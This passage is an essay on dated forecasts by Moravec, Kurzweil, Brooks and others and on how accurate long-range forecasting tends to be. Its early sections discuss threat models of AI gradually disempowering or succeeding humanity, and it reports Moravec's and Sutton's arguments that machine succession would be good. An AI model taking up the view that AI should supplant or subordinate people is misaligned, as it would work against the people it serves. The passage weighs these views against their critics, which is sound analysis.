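People might also lose the protection of law even if no machine breaks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has long been around 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them content. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would disappear. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

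Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. This is Moravec's ratio, measured in influence instead of numbers. In absolute disempowerment, the only one of the two that amounts to displacement, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because supply chains for human goods fall into disuse.

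Oil states give some idea of how a government behaves when it does not need its citizens' taxes. Many are autocratic, which supports the argument, but several pay their citizens generously, and Norway has remained a democracy. These governments still rely on people as soldiers and officials, so they are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism has some merit, because a society that can no longer feed its people may also be unable to keep its chip factories running. It applies less if machines have already taken over the factories.

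### Joy's proposal to stop the research

Joy worried most about self-replication. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies, instead of relying on markets or laws to manage the machines once they existed.

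According to Ceptual Institute's notes on the Stanford symposium, Moravec replied that relinquishment could not work because the technologies were so easy to develop. Merkle argued that a ban would prevent the research needed to understand the dangers, and that people would die whom the technology could have saved. According to csy, he wanted to find out first whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". A ban that 99.99 per cent of developers obeyed would leave the technology to the least responsible 0.01 per cent.

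Merkle's argument is strongest for something like a microscopic replicator, where one release could be enough. It is weaker for advanced AI, which needs huge numbers of chips from a supply chain that depends on a single company's machines. Joy and his critics all assumed that knowledge would be the main requirement. Because AI depends so heavily on hardware, governments could slow it considerably even if they could not stop everyone. But Joy's own historical example is discouraging, because the United States' 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control failed even though very few countries could have built a bomb.

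### Merging with the machines

People might instead avoid being replaced by machines by joining them. In Moravec's essay, a surgeon transfers a person's mind to a computer, where it can think a thousand times faster, travel by radio and keep backup copies in case of accident. Transferred minds can also exchange memories and skills. Moravec expected them to replace their own abilities with better ones from elsewhere so often that they would gradually lose their individuality and become a "community mind". He wanted to include whales and elephants, while simpler organisms would contribute only the information in their DNA. Biological life would still end in this version, even if everyone took part willingly, and Joy doubted that what remained would be human.

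The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes a merger in which people keep their bodies. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he starts from an experiment with 60 small wells, each holding a community of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the communities and used two samples from each of the others to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. Both colours survived when the experimenters instead kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, because selection between communities overcame the advantage of the green cells' faster growth.

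Rainey thinks a simple rule could do the same for people and AI. If every child received a device containing what the parents' devices had learned, each family and its AI would differ from others, pass on their features and leave different numbers of descendants. Natural selection could then act on the family and its AI as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology of his later work with Michael Hochberg, suggests that people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening.

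Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares people to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. People could similarly become essential but subordinate to AI, and having created it would not protect them. He adds that companies might become this kind of composite of people and AI if AI stored all their routines and could copy them into new companies, which would then recruit people willing to follow those routines.

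Selection on families would be slow. Kelly pointed out in 2000 that the year 2100 was only four human generations away, while AI models now go out of date within months. Companies could change much faster. But neither selection on families nor selection on companies would amount to displacement. The ancestors of mitochondria did very well by numbers alone, since a typical human cell contains hundreds of mitochondria.

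### Whether succession would be good

Moravec hoped that machines would succeed us. He regarded them as humanity's children and argued in 1978 that a civilisation confined to biology would eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it could not survive. Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of starting an age in which intelligent beings are designed instead of merely reproduced, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt, and Penrose used the word "horrific" twice in his review. Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton answered that people have little control over the distant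 future and should not feel entitled to it. This disagreement is about values, and settling it would not change how likely the forecast is to come true. Joy, for example, dreaded Moravec's future but found it believable.

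## How the dated forecasts have turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil dated their forecasts, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The table shows what kind of forecast each one was, because a forecaster can be right about how much computing a dollar will buy but wrong about what machines will do with it. He can also foresee an ability but not the method that produces it, or expect social changes that never follow. The table also includes two sceptics, the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

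| Forecast | Kind | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a trillion operations a second, with an Apollo-scale effort | Hardware | 1974 | About 1984 | Missed, but nobody made the effort |
| Moravec: the same speed, with a weapons laboratory's budget | Hardware | About 1980 | About 2000 | Met in 1996 |
| Moravec: 10 trillion operations a second for $10,000 | Hardware | 1988 | 2020 to 2030 | Met by 2017 |
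| Moravec: 100 trillion for $1,000 | Hardware | 1998 | About 2030 | Close in graphics-chip operations, far off in MIPS |
| Moravec: industrial vehicles that find their own way | Ability | 1999 | Before 2010 | Met, but large numbers came later |
| Moravec: a home vacuum cleaner that maps rooms and empties itself | Ability | 1999 | Before 2010 | About eight years late |
| Moravec: "universal robots" for simple chores | Ability | 1999 | About 2010 | Missed |
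| Moravec: robots with human intelligence | Ability | 1999 | About 2040 | Not yet due |
| Moravec: robots may be the world's largest industry | Social effect | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a brain's computing power for $4,000 | Hardware | 1999 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 370 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | Ability | 1999 | 2029 | Not yet due, but looks likely |
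| Kurzweil: people merge with AI | Social effect | 2005 | 2045 | Not yet due |
| Hut: perhaps a century before a computer beats people at Go | Ability | 1997 | About 2097 | Wrong by about 80 years |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Ability | 2018 | 2032 | Disputed |

### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec recalled in 2004 that thirty years earlier he had thought a trillion operations a second would match a brain. Intel had just put a computer on a chip, and he reckoned that an effort like the Apollo programme could link a million of them within ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for this. He then thought that AI researchers would have the necessary supercomputer in about 20 years if they got as much money as weapons laboratories did. A machine at Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory,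 passed a trillion operations a second in 1996, but it was used to simulate nuclear weapons.

In the mid-1980s Moravec gave up on AI supercomputers and raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10 trillion operations a second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to perform by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 100 trillion and lowered the computer's price to $1,000. He kept the date at about 2030 because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

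Most of the delay came from the smaller budget. For $10,000 to buy what $3 billion once did, the price of computing must halve about 18 times, which takes 27 years at the rate Moravec used in the 1970s. The tenfold higher estimate for the brain adds another five years. His original date of 1984 therefore becomes 2016, near the 2020 to 2030 he gave in 1988. He had been much too hopeful about funding, but his view of the hardware trend was fairly consistent.

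### The hardware on sale in 2026

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. The forecast came true early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech passed that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2017 a $699 graphics card, NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti, had a peak speed of 11 trillion operations a second.

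The forecast of 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 is harder to judge. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 card, launched in 2025 at $999, can perform up to 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The RTX 5090 can perform up to 105 trillion and launched at $1,999, which is roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. However, shops have often charged more, and a buyer still needs the rest of the computer. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years or so, a $1,000 card will pass 100 trillion before 2030.

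But Moravec counted instructions, which are larger units than the operations used to rate graphics chips. His *Rise of the Robots* (1999) gives adding two ten-digit numbers, or storing the result in memory, as examples of one instruction. A graphics chip sends a single instruction to a group of 32 circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as 64 operations. Counted in instructions, the RTX 5080 runs at under 900,000 MIPS, less than 1 per cent of the 100 million that Moravec thought a brain needed. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing 15 billion instructions a second, runs at 240,000 MIPS.

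The higher count is fairer for edge detection, the work on which Moravec based his estimate, because it repeats one calculation all over an image, which graphics chips do well. Tasks such as planning are better judged by the lower count, since each step may depend on the result of the last. The RTX 5080 is already fast enough by Grace's conversion of MIPS into floating-point operations. The forecast failed more clearly on memory, as Moravec thought a brain stored 100 million megabytes, about 6,000 times as much as the card holds.

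### Robots at work

In 1999 only about 10,000 mobile robots were working worldwide, and most followed wires buried in factory floors. Customers wanted robots that could be installed without a specialist and run for six months without getting lost or falling down the stairs. Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with a guppy's brain, would be enough computing power for such robots. He planned a camera-covered "navigation head" the size of a basketball that could be fitted to forklifts and floor scrubbers.

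This was a good forecast. Seegrid, a company Moravec co-founded, was building self-navigating vehicles by 2004. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks 2025) describes a "golden age" for putting robots to work, with mature mapping software and plenty of onboard computing. A $3 processor now outperforms the main processors in robots from 15 years ago. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, though many of its machines follow coded markers on the floor, as older factory robots did.

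Moravec expected the next product to be a $1,000 vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a house, recharge itself and empty its own dust. iRobot started selling the Roomba in 2002, sooner than he might have expected, but the early models had no map and wandered until they had covered most of the floor. A Roomba that mapped the house and emptied itself arrived in 2018, for about $950. Moravec was right about the market and almost right about the price, but the first successful product needed much less intelligence than he thought.

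After vacuum cleaners, Moravec expected human-sized robots that could run a program for almost any simple chore. The first generation would have 5,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard by 2010. Later generations would match a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a monkey at 5 million and, by about 2040, a human at 100 million. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) had given nearly the same dates but put human-level robots at only 3 million MIPS. Six years later, his estimate of the computing required was 33 times higher, but the final date was the same.

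The lizard stage has not arrived, 16 years after it was due. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reported in July 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has sold 55 million cleaning robots, so he has reason to know how hard this is. He also reported no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, one of the jobs Moravec had listed for lizard-stage robots.

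Lack of computing power no longer explains why robots struggle with household chores, because a desktop processor exceeds Moravec's estimate for a mouse's brain. In 1999 he proposed a test of his theory, which would be wrong if robots with as much computing power as an animal's whole brain still lacked one of the animal's skills. The theory comes close to failing that test on household chores. He could answer that his estimates for brains were too low, as several later estimates imply. He also understated what the job requires when he likened the first generation of robots to lizards, because even taking out the rubbish requires more than a lizard's abilities.

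The limits of robots' bodies may be a better explanation. Moravec thought that existing mechanical arms were good enough and only the artificial brain was missing. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that robots also lack good hands and the ability to sense and control force. Suction grippers have improved a lot, but hands with fingers have improved slowly. People also carry things with their elbows, hips and bellies, which robots rarely do.

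Moravec predicted more accurately how robots would learn. In 1993 he suggested testing their training programs in simulations on factory supercomputers, because trying them on real robots would be slow and dangerous. Engineers now commonly train walking robots in simulation. Brooks objects that this training leaves out too much of the physics of contact, and he thinks this is why robots can somersault on a stage but cannot cope with a towel on the floor.

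### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had already pointed out that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, even though people find them easier. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. In the early 1970s, programs could solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1993 computers played chess at grandmaster level, but engineers still could not build a robot that reliably moved the pieces.

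His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. We don't notice how good we are at seeing because everyone can do it, and we overrate our reasoning because nothing did it better until computers did.

The brain does some kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic, inefficiently. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec says that tens of billions of neurons work together to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would perform a trillion a second, a million times as many as an early computer. People were therefore comparing computers with the brain at its weakest task.

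The paradox has held up well for hands and legs, but less well for perception. Programs learned to recognise faces, speech and everyday objects before they could write a sensible essay. The amount of training data may matter as much as evolution in determining which skills are hard for machines. The web has enormous numbers of pictures and sentences, but hardly any record of what people's fingers feel when they tie a shoelace. Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data for dexterity. If he is right, better touch sensors could help more than faster chips.

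Driving shows how long it can take to automate the last part of a physical task. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crossed the United States and steered itself more than 95 per cent of the time, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Three decades later Waymo, Google's taxi company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its cars still send requests for help to remote staff when their software can't work out what to do.

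Moravec's timetable put abstract reasoning last, in the fourth generation of robots, even though his paradox implied that it was the easier problem. He expected conventional AI researchers to supply the reasoning programs, and the physical understanding developed in the third generation to give the programs' words their meaning. He was right that reasoning was easier, but wrong about the order. Language models learned to reason and converse from text, without bodies, before the first generation of universal robots had appeared.

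### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He expected much slower progress than the industry did, and he was usually right. He also tracks 20 forecasts that executives made about self-driving cars, mostly in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his scoring none of those had come true.

In most of his own predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These are easy to get right, because he also counts them as correct if the thing never happens. He made a harder forecast that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would build on research already published. He counts language models, which became famous in 2023 and use a design from 2017, as fulfilling this forecast. That is a generous reading, because language models are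 themselves a form of deep learning. He also admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

His mark for the taxi forecast is the least convincing. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within part of a city. By his own account, Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count it, because remote workers help the cars and the choice of stops is more limited than with a human driver. Waymo's cars do use remote help. During a power cut in December 2025, they sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that some blocked junctions while waiting for an answer.

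But Brooks does count remotely assisted taxis when judging another of his predictions, that they would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so counting them does not put that forecast at risk. If he also counted them for his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

Some of Brooks's criticisms of humanoid robots were also out of date when he made them. In January 2026 he wrote that they could not recharge themselves or get up after a fall. The Chinese company UBTech had shown a humanoid changing its own battery in 2025, and Unitree's G1 could already stand up again by itself. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. Moravec's forecast for 2010 was still wrong, but Brooks's pessimistic claims need checking too.

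### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count of only 108 predictions, with 89 judged entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

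Independent markers rated the same forecasts much less accurate. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

His predictions for 2019 were less accurate. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements. They judged the statement true or weakly true in about 24 per cent of their ratings, and plainly false in half. The statements that everyone rated false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. The most accurate statement was that a human underclass would still exist, which has little to do with technology.

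Part of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He marked his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct, partly because people carried music players in their pockets. One of his examples is a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked as correct the prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, by counting cameras and music players as computers. He may have meant this from the start, but few readers in 1999 would have guessed it.

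Another difference concerns forecasts that came true late. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012. He argues that the forecast was essentially right because his critics had expected such things decades later or never. That is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but three years is a large error in a ten-year forecast. It is also hard to say how late a forecast can be before it should count as wrong.

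The score also depends on whether the parts of a forecast are marked separately or together. One pair of predictions was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a mistaken forecast earned half marks. The opposite method counts a forecast as correct only if every part is right. If a forecast has four independent parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, all four will be true only 24 per cent of the time. The same forecaster could therefore score 70 per cent if the parts are marked separately or 24 per cent if they are marked together.

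Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that the volunteers may not have known about the latest products and so marked the forecasts too harshly. This could explain some of the disagreements, but not the one about the jacket. One commenter thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was more accurate about software. For example, machine translation and automatic captions became good enough for everyday use shortly before 2019.

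The hardware forecasts were far off. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would match the speed of the brain, which he put at 20 quadrillion operations a second. That budget was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough for a computer with four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards. Their combined peak speed was 54 trillion 32-bit operations a second, about 370 times too slow. Even with 16-bit numbers, they were nearly 50 times too slow.

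### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil has not changed his two most famous dates. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported in September 2026 that he still expects a breakthrough around 2029 and a merger of human and artificial intelligence by 2045, which could make people a million times more intelligent.

Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the 2029 date to Kurzweil's supposed belief in 1999 that human-level AI would require a trillion operations a second. This cannot be the whole basis, since Sandia's supercomputer had reached that speed three years earlier, and Kurzweil's own figure for a brain was 20,000 times higher. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2029. Allowing for inflation, an RTX 5090 graphics card costs about $1,000, but its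 32-bit speed is still 190,000 times too low to meet that prediction.

The ability Kurzweil predicted for 2029 is much closer. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it in writing would mistake it for a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute conversations with a human and a program at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a human character. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so this result does not settle it, but Kurzweil now looks likely to win.

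Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could prove right about what machines can do, although it was wrong about how they would learn to do it. Language models learned from text rather than brain scans, and used far more expensive computers than he had in mind. In a film he made about the singularity, his program fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he argues that his view of the future would still have been essentially correct.

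The 2045 date depends more directly on cheap hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s. If $2,000 buys 10¹⁴ now and speed per dollar doubles every two years, $1,000 will buy about 7 × 10¹⁶ in 2045, less than a billionth of what he expected. Better software might make up some of the difference, as it has so far, but his calculation for 2045 has failed by its own measure. Merging minds with machines also needs progress in medicine, which has not improved as quickly as chips have fallen in price.

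### Other sceptics, marked the same way

Sceptics made equally bad forecasts in the opposite direction. Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic. Google's self-driving cars were on public roads within six years. Levy and Murnane were partly right about rules, since much of a modern self-driving car's skill is learned instead of coming from hand-written rules. Modis was also too pessimistic about chips.

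The doubts about software that Holland expressed at the Stanford symposium have aged badly, and so far his view that intelligent machines would not arrive by 2100 has too. He did better in judging a lizard's problems harder than Go, since robots still cannot do the chores that Moravec assigned to a lizard.

Penrose and Searle gave no dates, so they could not miss one. That doesn't make them more accurate than Kurzweil, because a forecast that nothing can contradict has not been tested. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless assesses Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, another philosophical critic, using the same methods it applies to Kurzweil.

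The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* sceptically in 2005. He republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. This is a joke about a date that never gets closer, but taken literally it gives 2046, only a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

### Effects on society

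The forecasts of social change have been the least accurate so far. In 1993 Moravec thought that robots might become the largest industry on Earth in the 2010s. In 1999 he expected robotics to start overtaking information technology commercially once universal robots appeared, in about 2010. Neither happened. He also predicted companies with no human employees or investors, and a population living like comfortable retirees, but he gave no separate dates for these.

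Even a working robot would take time to change society. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and deployment comes after that. He cites a robot company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 per cent of American homes by 2030, or about 13 million robots. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. If 10,000 homes had a humanoid today, reaching 13 million at that rate would take 22 years.

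## How well forecasts made decades ahead do in general

Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks are too few forecasters to show how accurate long-range forecasts usually are. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for larger collections of old forecasts because the organisation uses long-range forecasts to decide on grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he could learn little from these collections and gives seven reasons.

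### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Forecasters in 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Other forecasts are precise enough to judge, such as one from 1972 that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. But even a forecast with numbers can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts as precise a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. That was right for new cars, which averaged 28.5, but wrong for all cars on the road taken together, which averaged about 22.

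The facts needed to judge a forecast can also be hard to find. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be 14 or older in 2000. The researchers who checked it had to guess, because their two sources disagreed and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters either didn't say how sure they were or used words such as "likely", which mean different things to different readers. Someone who gets half of their forecasts right is well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 per cent sure. Forecasters can also score well by predicting the obvious, and there is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard their forecasts were.

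Accuracy also brought little reward. The people who ran or paid for even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the forecasts, and few exercises had forecasters compete on the same questions. Some that did score forecasts used rules that don't reward honesty. The Brier score, which does, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

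Muehlhauser's remaining reasons apply even to forecasting exercises that were properly scored. Organisers rarely assigned forecasting methods at random, so it is hard to tell why some people did better. Their questions may also differ from the ones that matter now. For example, an expert's record on elections may be a poor guide to how accurate that expert will be about robots.

Moravec's hardware forecasts avoid several of these problems because they give a speed, a price and a date. The claim that machines will replace biological life has most of these problems. Its advocates have not said how much life would have to disappear for the claim to be true, and Bernal is one of the few who have given a probability.

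### The 100 innovations of *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

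The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The pass mark was strict, since one judge's "not yet" failed a forecast even if the other seven judges marked it 2.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. A second list indicates that they meant more than that most of these innovations had a good chance. It contained 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 per cent, so they must have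 considered the first 100 more likely than that.

If they were 90 per cent sure of each innovation and 45 per cent came true, their Brier score was 0.45, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.34 with 75 per cent confidence and 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time. Their list was still useful to anyone who ignored their confidence, because many of the innovations were far from obvious in 1967 and nearly half of the list came true.

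### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to collect the forecasts in their non-fiction. In about eight weeks Arb went through 475 files, roughly a third of that non-fiction, and scored hundreds of forecasts. It offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

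The table shows what share of the forecasts made at least 30 years ahead were correct. It leaves out any that Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss. "Difficult" forecasts are those that Arb thought went beyond the trends of the time.

| | All forecasts | Technology only | Difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
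| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that people could contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would be conquered and in another that people would still be looking for a cure.

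Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He concludes the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. He also thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty as probabilities.

The figures are less reliable than they look. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated forecasts. Arb also judged the forecasts' difficulty with hindsight, which can easily make a forecast that has come true seem more obvious than it was.

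### Luu's harsher marking

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and graded their forecasts as worded. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and Kurzweil scored 7 per cent. The business writer Patrick Dixon did best, at 10 per cent. Others, such as John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were too vague to score.

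For comparison, Luu looked at people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on a list of predictions he wrote in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu admits that choosing these people from memory could bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions were also for only five to ten years ahead, which should be easier.

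Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because Karnofsky drops near misses from the total, while Luu counts them as misses. If all of Arb's ambiguous forecasts and near misses count as wrong, Asimov's success rate falls from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. All three would still score far higher than Luu's futurists.

Arb and Luu differ more in what they accept as a forecast. Arb marked as correct a passage that only asks questions about how computers might affect professional sport, and some statements that something "may well" happen. Luu would have left these out, because nothing could prove them wrong. He also read the rest more literally. The samples differ too, since professional futurists become famous for bold claims, while the three novelists did not need to make them in their non-fiction.

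Karnofsky and Luu even disagree about how to interpret the same ratings. Karnofsky concluded from volunteers' ratings that 12 per cent of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were true. Luu objects that adding up the ratings is misleading because volunteers skipped statements as they pleased. He averaged the ratings for each statement instead, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But averaging pulls scores away from both extremes. Only 32 statements, or 30 per cent, came out as plainly "false", compared with about half of the individual ratings.

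Karnofsky asks whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and a hit rate of 40 per cent on detailed forecasts suggests that it isn't. Luu asks instead whether to believe a futurist who predicts a particular event by a particular date and explains why. Moravec and Kurzweil made predictions of this kind, so the low scores Luu gives futurists are the better guide to their forecasts.

Luu also doubts that today's forecasters are as careful as Karnofsky thinks. He discusses a model that Open Philanthropy used to estimate when AI might transform the economy. The model's probability of this by 2100 ranges from 34 to 88 per cent, depending mostly on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu says the modellers picked the size of that price drop "out of thin air". This seems too harsh for the next decade or two, for which past price trends are a reasonable guide. It is fairer for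 the rest of the century, because in the model computing improves roughly a millionfold, far beyond the efficiency ceiling that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for standard chips.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run the best-known studies of expert forecasting, once wrote that political and economic forecasters could not predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". His later results are more encouraging. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts he collected in 1988 and 1997. The study avoids several of the problems on Muehlhauser's list, because the forecasters gave probabilities and answered the same questions, and their forecasts were compared with a baseline.

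Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives their Brier scores. The last column gives the score for always forecasting the frequency with which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

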